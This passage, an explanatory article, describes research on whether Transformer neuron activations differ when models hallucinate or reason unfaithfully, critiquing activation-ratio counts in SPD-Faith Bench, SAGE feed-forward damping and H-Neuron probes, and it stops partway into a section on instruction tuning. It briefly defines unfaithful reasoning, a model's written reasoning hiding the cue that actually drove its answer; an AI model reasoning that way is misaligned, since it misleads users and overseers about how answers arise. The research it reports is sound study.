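# Neuron activation patterns in hallucination and shortcut learning in Transformers

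## Neurons, layers, hallucinations and shortcuts

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), two thirds of its parameters are in its feed-forward layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of units called neurons. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record the activity of every neuron while the model writes. Some researchers have used such recordings to study whether neurons behave differently when a model states a falsehood (a hallucination) or reaches its answer through a superficial cue (a shortcut). *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that they do, and infers that hallucination may involve a change in the model's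 internal computation.

### One token through one block

Given the question "Which city is the capital of Australia?", the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by addition, so what it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

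Attention moves information between positions. At the question mark, for instance, an attention layer can bring in what earlier layers computed at "capital" and "Australia". The feed-forward layer then processes each position on its own. In most recent models it has this form:

FFN(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position, after a normalisation step that the formula omits. The three W's are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The function σ is SiLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z) (*GLU Attention Improve Transformer*, 2025). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) proposed this gated design under the name SwiGLU, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted it (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive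 Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

A neuron is one coordinate of the vector inside the outer brackets, just before W_down. Neuron i owns one row of W_gate (call it g_i), one row of W_up (u_i) and one column of W_down (d_i). Its activation is a single number, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of columns:

a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

FFN(x) = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_n d_n

Each neuron adds a multiple of its fixed column to the residual stream, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. The multiple can be negative because u_i · x can be. If g_i · x is 2 and u_i · x is −0.5, SiLU gives about 1.76 and the activation is about −0.88, so the neuron subtracts its column. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress this point in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, since older accounts treated a neuron as either off or positive.

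In an older layer with the ReLU function, which sets every negative number to zero, an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. In a SiLU layer almost no activation is exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a rule for which neurons count as "active", and different rules can give different totals. Comparing neurons by the size of their activations can also mislead, because a neuron with a large a_i adds little to the residual stream if its column d_i is short.

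### Feed-forward layers as memories

The search for neurons with particular roles draws heavily on an interpretation of older, ungated layers that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020. They treated the rows of the first matrix as keys and the columns of the second as values. Each key matches a pattern in the text so far, and the strength of the match determines how much of the corresponding value the layer adds to its output.

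To test this, the researchers used a language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in layer 1 responded most strongly to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1–9, while patterns based on meaning were more common in layers 10–16.

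The evidence on values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that actually followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In layers 1–10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random tokens but still a small minority of neurons. The same paper gives reason to doubt that an answer can be attributed to one neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

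*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how one neuron's contribution changes the output. If e_w is the vector that the model uses to score token w, then adding the neuron's contribution a_i d_i to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(e_w · a_i d_i). (This treats the residual stream at that layer as if it went straight to the output, with no later layers.) A neuron therefore promotes the tokens whose vectors point the same way as its contribution. When annotators examined the top 30 tokens for a sample of value vectors in the 16-layer model, they could assign 55.1% of the tokens to a recognisable concept, against 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. When the researchers raised the weights of ten value vectors in GPT-2, the toxicity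 of its text fell by almost half.

A year earlier, Dai and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that store particular facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) traces this idea to the key-value view. Dai and colleagues identified about four "knowledge neurons" per fact on average, most of them in the topmost layers. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. If a few neurons carry a fact, a few others might behave abnormally when the model gets that fact wrong.

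*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons tied to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. Switching off more of these neurons impaired recall of more facts, which suggests that knowledge is spread over many neurons. Some neurons also served several relations. Gerstner and Schütze review a more basic objection to studying single neurons, which is that the meaningful unit may be a direction that combines several neurons. If so, examining neurons one at a time would miss it.

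Single neurons can still be useful to study despite this objection. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) extended the key-value analysis to gated layers and compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. Neurons and features scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability tests. This supports studying neurons, but it is far from showing that any given neuron has only one function.

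### Errors, shortcuts and detectors

A hallucination is fluent output that is factually false or that the input does not support. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a hallucination because it is false. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true, but it is a hallucination in a summary of an article that never mentions the capital. A study that measures one kind of hallucination may not measure the other.

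Unfaithful reasoning is a stated chain of reasoning that does not match the evidence or the process behind the answer. Suppose a prompt includes a remark that the user's teacher thinks the answer is Sydney. If the model answers "Sydney" because of the remark but cites only population in its written reasoning, that reasoning is unfaithful. It would be unfaithful even if the teacher were right, and a wrong answer can come with faithful reasoning.

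The standard account of shortcuts is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. One example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, and did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals.

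Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe a shortcut in the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. In the usual training data, words such as "no" and "never" occur disproportionately in contradictions, and models tend to predict "contradiction" whenever these words appear. A model that does this will wrongly label "The shop is never open at midnight" as contradicting "The shop is open only from nine in the morning to six in the evening". If "midnight" is changed to "noon", the same rule gives the correct label. A shortcut can therefore produce right answers as well as wrong ones, so comparing right answers with wrong ones is not the same as comparing intended reasoning with a shortcut.

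After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one according to the probabilities (sampling). Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 30%. Greedy decoding returns the correct answer, while sampling returns "Sydney" 30% of the time. If the model had given "Sydney" 70%, greedy decoding would have been wrong every time.

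Researchers usually test whether activations carry information about errors by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. For example, they might collect a thousand answers to factual questions, label each as right or wrong, record the neuron activations during each answer, and train a probe to predict the label. A probe that gives weight to only a few neurons also identifies which neurons are useful for the prediction. Researchers found "H-Neurons" (hallucination-associated neurons) this way.

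A common metric for such a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, it ranks three in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.75.

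A high probe score can overstate what a network has learned. In one test, Ye and colleagues trained probes on feed-forward neurons to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment. At layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes reached an average accuracy of 0.876, compared with 0.837 on an untrained, randomly initialised network. Much of what a probe finds can evidently come from the input text itself, because even an untrained network's activations carry information about the text.

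### The claim and its parts

The claim appears in appendix D.4 of *SPD-Faith Bench*, a paper about multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Lv and colleagues write that, according to several studies, wrong or unfaithful behaviour often occurs together with distinctive activations or "abnormal neuron utilization", especially in the middle and later parts of the network. They infer that hallucinations may reflect more than surface-level decoding errors and may correspond to "systematic shifts in internal computational pathways". They offer the general observation as background to an experiment in which they count active neurons in their own models.

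They give no citations for it. The appendix opens by citing the two papers by Geva and colleagues and one by Yu and Ananiadou (2024), but these support a different statement, about what feed-forward layers do in general. Neither paper by Geva and colleagues set out to compare hallucinated with correct answers. The appendix also conflates unfaithfulness with hallucination when it refers, a few lines later, to "unfaithful (hallucinated) responses".

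Taken apart, the claim comes to four statements:

1. Neuron activations differ when the output is wrong or unfaithful.
2. The difference lies mainly in middle and deep layers, roughly the second and last thirds of the stack.
3. The difference marks a systematic change in how the model works, beyond the variation that any two inputs produce.
4. The error arises in the computation and not in decoding.

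One could accept the first of these and reject the rest. Showing that activations differ requires a set of right and wrong answers, a measure, and a test on answers not used to choose the measure. The right and wrong answers should also be similar in other respects. Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions on rarer topics and may be longer, and each of these differences could alter activations whether or not the answer is false.

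Testing the claim about layers requires the same measure at every depth, because layers differ even when the model answers correctly. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, neurons in early-middle layers mostly strengthen a direction already present in the residual stream, while neurons in later layers tend more towards weakening it. A high or low value in a deep layer therefore means little unless it is compared with the value for correct answers in the same layer.

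The hardest part of the claim to establish is that the differences are systematic. Questions about Australia and Peru produce different activations even if the model answers both correctly. A systematic difference should recur across topics, datasets and preferably models, and it should be larger than the difference in an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Even then, it might be a by-product of the error. Changing the neurons and observing the output tests more directly whether they contribute to the error.

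One cannot tell from the activations alone whether an error arose in computation or in decoding. In the earlier example, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 60%, but sampling may still pick "Sydney". The model then takes "Sydney" as part of its input for the next token, and from there on its activations differ from those of a run that picked "Canberra". A researcher who averages activations over the whole answer would find a difference between the right and the wrong response, even though the error came from the random draw. Separating the two cases requires looking at the activations and probabilities before the first wrong token.

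## Counting active neurons in faithful and unfaithful answers

The neuron count in appendix D.4 is a small part of a study that Lv and colleagues published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They mainly investigated whether multimodal models reason from what is in an image or invent a plausible story about it.

### Two questions about one pair of pictures

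The benchmark consists of 3,000 pairs of photographs. To make each pair, Lv and colleagues took a photograph from COCO, a standard collection of labelled images, and had a language model pick an object and choose whether to recolour, move or remove it. An image-editing model filled any gap the edit left, and human annotators threw out pairs with visible flaws. The two pictures differ in one respect in 2,000 pairs and in two to five respects in the other 1,000.

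The researchers then asked the model "Are the two pictures the same?" and, separately, "Are the two pictures different?" The pictures always differ, so the right answers are no and yes. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself. In one example, a model first says that two pictures of a bedroom are the same, including the mosquito net over the bed. When asked whether they are different, it also says yes, because the net is green in the left picture and purple in the right.

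Lv and colleagues tested 12 models this way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy single-difference pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, the rate rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, it fell from 23.0% to 12.2%, but the model was no better at detecting differences in the hard pairs. It answered that the pictures were the same on 76.0% of easy pairs and 90.1% of hard ones. Subtracting the contradictions leaves about 78% of hard pairs on which it missed the difference and then answered consistently with that mistake. Sorting this model's answers by consistency alone would therefore put many false answers in the faithful group.

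The paper describes two ways these failures happen. Sometimes the model's attention never settles on the part of the image that changed, and its answer is a guess. At other times attention falls on the right part, but the text describes something else. In Qwen2.5-VL, the share of attention going to the image also shrinks as the answer gets longer. Lv and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward layers then replace the missing visual evidence with associations from training, so they next examined neurons.

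### The activation ratio

Of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation, SiLU(g_i · x) and u_i · x, the count in appendix D.4 uses only the first, the gate value. For each neuron in layer l, Lv and colleagues add up the gate values over the T tokens of a response and check the sign of the total:

active_i = 1 if SiLU(g_i · x_1) + … + SiLU(g_i · x_T) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The activation ratio R_l is the share of the layer's neurons that pass this test. If 4,000 neurons out of 10,000 pass, R_l is 0.4. To compare the two groups of responses, they average R_l within each group and subtract:

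ΔR_l = (average R_l over unfaithful responses) − (average R_l over faithful responses)

A ΔR_l of 0.05 in a layer of 10,000 neurons means that unfaithful responses activate 500 more neurons on average.

On the image pairs, ΔR_l was mostly below 0.1, and the figure caption describes the faithful and unfaithful patterns as similar. So the benchmark the researchers built to study unfaithfulness gives the claim little support. The difference was larger in a second set of responses, to what the paper calls complex cognitive tasks (the caption identifies them as cognition tasks from MME, a general benchmark for multimodal models). GPT-4o judged the faithfulness of these responses. Here ΔR_l reached 0.22 in "middle-to-deep layers", which Lv and colleagues interpret as a fundamental shift in the model's internal state.

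A difference of 0.22 is large, but the paper gives little with which to assess it. Neither the appendix nor the caption names the model, and the text gives no layer numbers, sample sizes or uncertainty intervals. If R_l varied between responses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of ΔR_l would be about 0.045 with ten responses in each group and about 0.0045 with a thousand. The 0.22 is also the peak across all layers, and the peak of many noisy values tends to overstate the real difference. Shuffling the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" many times would show how high the peak gets by chance.

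It's also hard to tell what explains the difference between 0.1 and 0.22. Lv and colleagues attribute it to the step from perception to complex reasoning. But the two sets also contain different questions, their answers probably differ in length, and the grouping on the second set depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

GPT-4o also judges consistency on the image task, and two worked examples cast doubt on its judgments. In one, both answers, as printed, mention only a truck changing from blue to red, but GPT-4o's analysis also lists a missing car and a green bus as points of agreement. In the other, it marks "pink" for the phone in the left picture and "blue" for the phone in the right picture as a contradiction, even though the statements describe different pictures. Such errors might well cancel out over a large sample, but the size of the cognitive set is unknown.

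### What a sign leaves out

Keeping only the sign of each neuron's summed gate values discards most of the information about what the neuron did. A neuron whose gate values add up to 0.01 counts the same as one whose values add up to 500. The count also ignores the up-projection, u_i · x, so a neuron can count as active even if this second factor is close to zero at every token and the neuron writes almost nothing to the residual stream. R_l could therefore rise while the layer's total output falls. The contribution score, which a later study uses to select neurons, measures what each neuron writes.

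The sum also behaves strangely because SiLU is very asymmetric. A gate input of +3 gives a gate value of about 2.86, while an input of −4 gives only about −0.07, so it takes 40 tokens at −4 to outweigh one token at +3.

Take a neuron whose gate input is +3 on a random 2% of tokens and −4 on the rest. It behaves in exactly the same way at every token, whatever the length of the response. Its chance of counting as active nevertheless depends heavily on length:

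| Tokens in the response | Tokens at +3 needed for a positive sum | Chance that the neuron counts as active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18% |
| 40 | 1 | 55% |
| 41 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 25 | about 15% |

The first row is the chance that at least one of ten tokens is at +3, which is 1 − 0.98^10. Up to 40 tokens, one such token is enough to make the neuron active, so the chance grows with length. At 41 tokens it takes two, and the chance drops by more than half. In very long responses the chance falls towards zero because this neuron's average gate value is slightly negative (about −0.013). A neuron with a slightly positive average would be active in almost all very long responses.

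In a real layer the neurons have different thresholds, so the jumps should largely even out, but the dependence on length may remain. If a layer contained only neurons like this one, R_l would be about 0.14 higher for 100-token responses than for 10-token responses, more than most of the differences on the image task. Between 10 and 40 tokens the gap would be 0.37, well above the 0.22 on the cognitive set. No actual layer is like that, and the direction of the effect depends on the mix of neurons. The example only shows that a difference in length could produce a ΔR_l of this size without any change in how neurons behave per token.

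Whether it did so depends on how long the responses were, and Lv and colleagues report neither average lengths nor any attempt to match them. Their printed examples vary considerably in length. One model, shown pictures of a family holding frisbees, uses 20 words to say that the pictures are the same and 58 to say that they are different, because the longer answer lists the colour of every frisbee.

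The same count can also miss an important neuron. Suppose a neuron's gate input is +3 at the token where the model outputs "same" rather than "different", and −4 at each of the 60 tokens that follow. The sum is negative, so the neuron counts as inactive for the whole response.

### Counting token by token

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the arithmetic problem with length in an earlier study, *ParamMute*. They used the same ratio and the same difference, but checked the sign at each token before averaging. The neuron in the example is then active on 2% of tokens on average, whether the response is short or long. Dividing Lv and colleagues' sum by the number of tokens would not fix the problem, because a negative sum stays negative.

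Huang and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model with 32 layers. Unfaithful answers had a higher activation ratio in layers 20–29, and most other layers showed little difference. The ratio in the deeper layers also correlated with unfaithfulness at p < 0.05. Their dataset contains 24,308 faithful and 7,318 unfaithful answers to questions from six existing collections. These results are better evidence than the plot in appendix D.4 that activation ratios can differ between groups, even after length cancels out of the formula.

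However, it doesn't remove the other differences between the groups. To build the dataset, Huang and colleagues asked the model each question several times without any supporting document and kept the most frequent answer if it appeared often enough. Two other language models then judged whether this answer conflicted with a document containing the right one. An "unfaithful" answer is therefore one the model gave from memory that conflicts with the document, so comparing the two groups is close to comparing questions the model answers correctly from memory with questions it gets wrong.

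The two groups also draw on the six collections in very different proportions. SearchQA supplies 44% of the faithful answers but only 20% of the unfaithful ones, while NewsQA supplies under 2% of the faithful answers and 12% of the unfaithful ones. If questions about news articles activate more neurons in layers 20–29 for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, that alone would create a gap. Comparing the two groups within each collection could test this. The formula is also written for an ungated layer, so it too omits the up-projection.

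### Similarity between the two answers

Lv and colleagues have other measurements that point towards the deeper layers. They compared the residual stream during the answer to "same?" with the residual stream during the answer to "different?", using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the faithful cases the paper shows, where the model answered both questions consistently, the similarity averaged above 0.95 across all layers. In the unfaithful cases, it fell to about 0.83 in the middle-to-deep layers. Lv and colleagues call this a "mode switch", in which the two questions set off separate lines of reasoning, neither based on a stable view of the images.

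A simpler explanation is that contradictory answers contain different words. In the truck example, the two consistent answers end with the same sentence, which describes the truck as blue on the left and red on the right, so their hidden states are almost certain to be similar. The two frisbee answers share little beyond their opening words. A residual stream that encodes the text so far will diverge when the text diverges, whether or not anything has gone wrong in the model.

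A better comparison would use pairs of correct answers that differ in wording as much as the contradictory ones do. Another option is to compare the vectors at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The questions still differ by a word, but equally in both groups. If the gap between faithful and unfaithful cases already appeared there, differences between the answers could not explain it.

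Lv and colleagues also measured how much each sublayer changes the direction of the residual stream, by taking the cosine similarity between the vector before the sublayer's addition and the vector after it. For attention sublayers, the similarity was about the same in faithful and unfaithful cases, but for feed-forward sublayers it was sharply lower in unfaithful cases, which means they changed the stream's direction more.

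Different wording could also explain this, but less easily, because it would have to affect the feed-forward sublayers and not attention. One possible reason is that feed-forward layers respond strongly to the particular token at each position, and a list of frisbee colours contains different tokens from a general statement that nothing has changed. The measurement is at least consistent with a difference in the feed-forward layers' output. However, it concerns their combined output, which could change while R_l stayed constant, or the reverse.

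### Damping the feed-forward layers

The nearest thing to an intervention in the paper is SAGE, a three-stage method for making the models' answers more faithful without retraining. The first stage increases attention to the image. The second compares what the attention and feed-forward sublayers of a block add to the residual stream, and if the two updates diverge by more than a set threshold, it multiplies the feed-forward output by 0.9. The third runs the model again with important parts of the image hidden, and boosts the tokens that become less likely without them.

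Lv and colleagues added the stages one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With only the first stage, the consistency score (how well the specific differences named in the two answers agree, according to GPT-4o) was 39.1. Adding the feed-forward damping raised it to 40.3 and increased the share of described differences that matched a real one from 30.5% to 30.9%. Damping helped more with identifying the right kind of object, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 37.2 to 41.4. The third stage raised consistency to 43.8 and the share of real differences to 33.7%, both larger gains than those from damping.

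They also varied the strength of the damping and measured the total score on MME:

| Factor applied to the feed-forward output | MME score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no damping) | 1,452 |
| 0.9 | 1,521 |
| 0.8 | 1,480 |
| 0.7 | 1,430 |
| 0.6 | 1,351 |

Mild damping helps but strong damping does harm, as one would expect if the feed-forward layers supply both useful knowledge and unwanted guesses. The best score is the same as the one the paper reports elsewhere for LLaVA-1.5-7B with SAGE on MME's perception tasks, so this test apparently used perception questions, whereas the 0.22 peak in neuron activity came from the cognition tasks.

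None of this tests the neuron count directly. The divergence between two updates triggers damping, and R_l plays no part. Lv and colleagues don't report results for damping the same number of randomly chosen layers, so the gain might come from weakening feed-forward layers in general, without detecting abnormal ones. And because the factor of 0.9 applies to the whole layer, the result would be the same whether a few neurons or all of them caused the errors.

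## Selecting the neurons that predict hallucination

The activation ratio and the damping in SAGE both treat a layer as a whole. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts that an answer is false. They used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model had no document to consult, so "hallucination" here means a factual error. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model answered, then trained a probe that could use only a few neurons. H-Neurons are the neurons that the probe gives a positive weight.

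### Questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong

A single wrong answer may be due to chance in sampling, so Gao and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or incorrectly all ten times. Refusals such as "I don't know" did not count as incorrect answers. This left 1,000 questions of each kind.

Nearly all the errors that pass this strict filter are ones the model makes almost every time, so they form a much cleaner set for studying computation than single wrong answers do. In the earlier example, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 30%. The sampling settings restrict each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, so only these two remain and the chance of "Sydney" rises to one third. Ten wrong answers in a row would then occur about once in 59,000 attempts,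 compared with about 60% of attempts if the model were wrong 95% of the time.

The model may give a different wrong answer each time, though. If it is asked ten times where an obscure footballer was born, it might name ten different towns. Every answer would be wrong because the model hasn't learned the birthplace, but sampling would determine which town it named each time.

The filter probably also widens the usual gap in difficulty and familiarity between the two groups of questions. A probe trained on them might learn to recognise unfamiliar subjects, which helps predict errors but isn't the same as recognising false answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question could separate the two, but this requires questions the model gets right only some of the time, and the filter removes them all.

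### The contribution score

In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only "Sydney" is false. Gao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mark the answer tokens in each response, and measured neurons separately on those tokens and on the rest. According to the notes to their published code, they got higher accuracy by training on the answer tokens than on the whole response.

At each token, they scored every neuron by the size of what it wrote to the residual stream, relative to the size of the layer's whole output. In the notation used so far, the score of neuron i at token t is:

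CETT_i,t = ‖a_i,t d_i‖ / ‖FFN(x_t)‖

Unlike the sign count in *SPD-Faith Bench*, this reflects how much the neuron writes, but not whether it adds its column or subtracts it.

Suppose a layer writes vectors of only two numbers. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and the column (1.5, 0), so it writes (3, 0). Neuron 2 writes (0, 4). Together they write (3, 4), which has length 5, and their scores are 3/5 and 4/5. Now add a neuron that writes (0, −4) and cancels neuron 2:

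| Neuron | What it writes | Score with neurons 1 and 2 only | Score with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 3 | (0, −4) | n/a | 1.33 |
| Sum of scores | | 1.40 | 3.67 |

The scores add up to more than 1 in both cases. (They can never add up to less than 1, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.) They are not shares of a whole, so it is misleading for Gao and colleagues to describe the score as the "fraction of the information flow" attributable to a neuron.

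A more practical problem is that a neuron could score higher on false answers simply because its layer's total output is smaller there. In the example, neuron 1 writes the same vector in both cases, but its score rises from 0.6 to 1 because the other two neurons cancel each other out. If the length of the layer's total output fell by a fifth, every neuron that still wrote the same vector would score a quarter higher. Recording the score's numerator and denominator separately would show whether this happens.

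Dividing by the layer's output is meant to keep deep layers from dominating the comparison. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of a neuron's output in LLaMA-2 7B grows with depth. The name CETT also comes from their paper, where it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and is calculated for a group of neurons. They removed every neuron whose output was below a threshold and divided the length of the removed neurons' combined output by the length of the layer's output. Removing about 70% of neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. Gao and colleagues calculated the same ratio for one neuron at a time.

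A later paper on H-Neurons, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), expands the name differently and defines the score as a_i‖d_i‖. This version keeps the sign and doesn't divide by the layer's output, so its values can't be compared with those of Gao and colleagues.

### From scores to a few neurons

For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. Each response thus supplies two training examples, and 2,000 responses supply 4,000. Only the answer tokens of false responses get the label 1. The answer tokens of correct responses and the other tokens of all responses get the label 0. (The equation printed in the paper has the labels of true and false answers reversed, but the surrounding text and the published code follow the scheme described here.)

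The probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's average score x_j by a learned weight θ_j, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p that the example has label 1:

p = sigmoid(θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_D x_D)

D is the number of neurons in the model, which is 348,160 for Gemma-3-4B (34 layers of 10,240). With so many more neurons than examples, an unrestricted probe could fit its training data perfectly and learn nothing general. Training therefore minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

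−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ (|θ_1| + … + |θ_D|)

The first sum runs over the training examples, and y is the label. The second part, an L1 penalty, grows by λ for each unit of weight, so a neuron keeps a non-zero weight only if it improves the predictions by enough to outweigh the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero. If several neurons carry almost the same information, the probe may keep one and drop the others, which makes the choice partly arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports nine neurons from an adapted version of the method on Gemma-3-4B, whereas the proportion in Gao and colleagues' paper implies about 35.

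Gao and colleagues included the non-answer tokens so that the probe would not select neurons involved in writing in general. But half of the examples from answer tokens have label 1, while none from the other tokens do, so a neuron that is active on every answer, true or false, helps the probe and can get a positive weight. Some H-Neurons could be of this kind. They wouldn't make the detection results look better, since the tests use only answer tokens, but they would matter in an experiment that switches H-Neurons off. In the notes to the code, Gao and colleagues recommend comparing only true and false answer tokens for the highest accuracy.

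The value of λ determines how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues tried several values and chose the one that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA performance favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without much harm. Good performance on TriviaQA after suppression is therefore partly a result of the selection, and is not independent evidence that H-Neurons are unnecessary for answering correctly.

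### Detection in six models

For the tests, Gao and colleagues drew one answer per question and kept equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained the probe on TriviaQA alone but also tested it on NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist, a set of questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap". As a control, they trained a second probe on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the H-Neurons in percent, followed by that of the random neurons:

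| Model | Neurons selected per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
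| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On the three sets of real questions, H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model, by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 on the other two. This is good evidence for the first part of the claim in *SPD-Faith Bench*, that some neurons' activity differs when the output is wrong. The pattern appears in three model families, and the tests used answers held out from training.

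The comparison with random neurons is a fairly easy test, because the method searches the whole model for the neurons that best predict errors. Those neurons should outperform a random set if any neurons predict errors at all. The random neurons also score above 50% on all three sets of real questions. In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 randomly chosen neurons classify 62% of TriviaQA answers correctly. Information about errors therefore seems to be spread widely through the network, though it is weaker outside the selected neurons.

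According to the notes to the code, a probe with a different penalty, which spreads weight over every neuron, is typically only 1–3% more accurate than the probe that uses the small set. So a very small number of neurons can supply most of the information this kind of probe can use, though other neurons may carry the same information.

Detectors with accuracies like these are useful for research but would make poor warning systems. Suppose one answer in ten is false, and a detector correctly classifies 83.6% of true answers and 83.6% of false ones, as Gemma-3-27B's would if its errors were evenly divided between the two. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag about 84 of the 100 false ones and 148 of the 900 true ones, so almost two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

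Accuracy on invented entities ranges from 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B to 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The second figure is lower than the accuracy of both random neurons and guessing, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that H-Neurons do better in all models and settings. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the signal disappeared or the cut-off between "true" and "false" was in the wrong place for these questions. AUROC would help to distinguish the two because it needs no cut-off.

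Even the high scores on this set are hard to compare with the others. Volor pri octacap does not exist, so a model asked who manufactures it can only respond faithfully by questioning the name or admitting ignorance. The probe has to distinguish invented answers from refusals here, whereas on TriviaQA it learned to distinguish false answers from true ones. Refusals use quite different words from answers, which may be why random neurons in Mistral-7B already reach 80.9%.

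### Before and after instruction tuning

In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Gao and colleagues asked whether H-Neurons appear only in this later stage.

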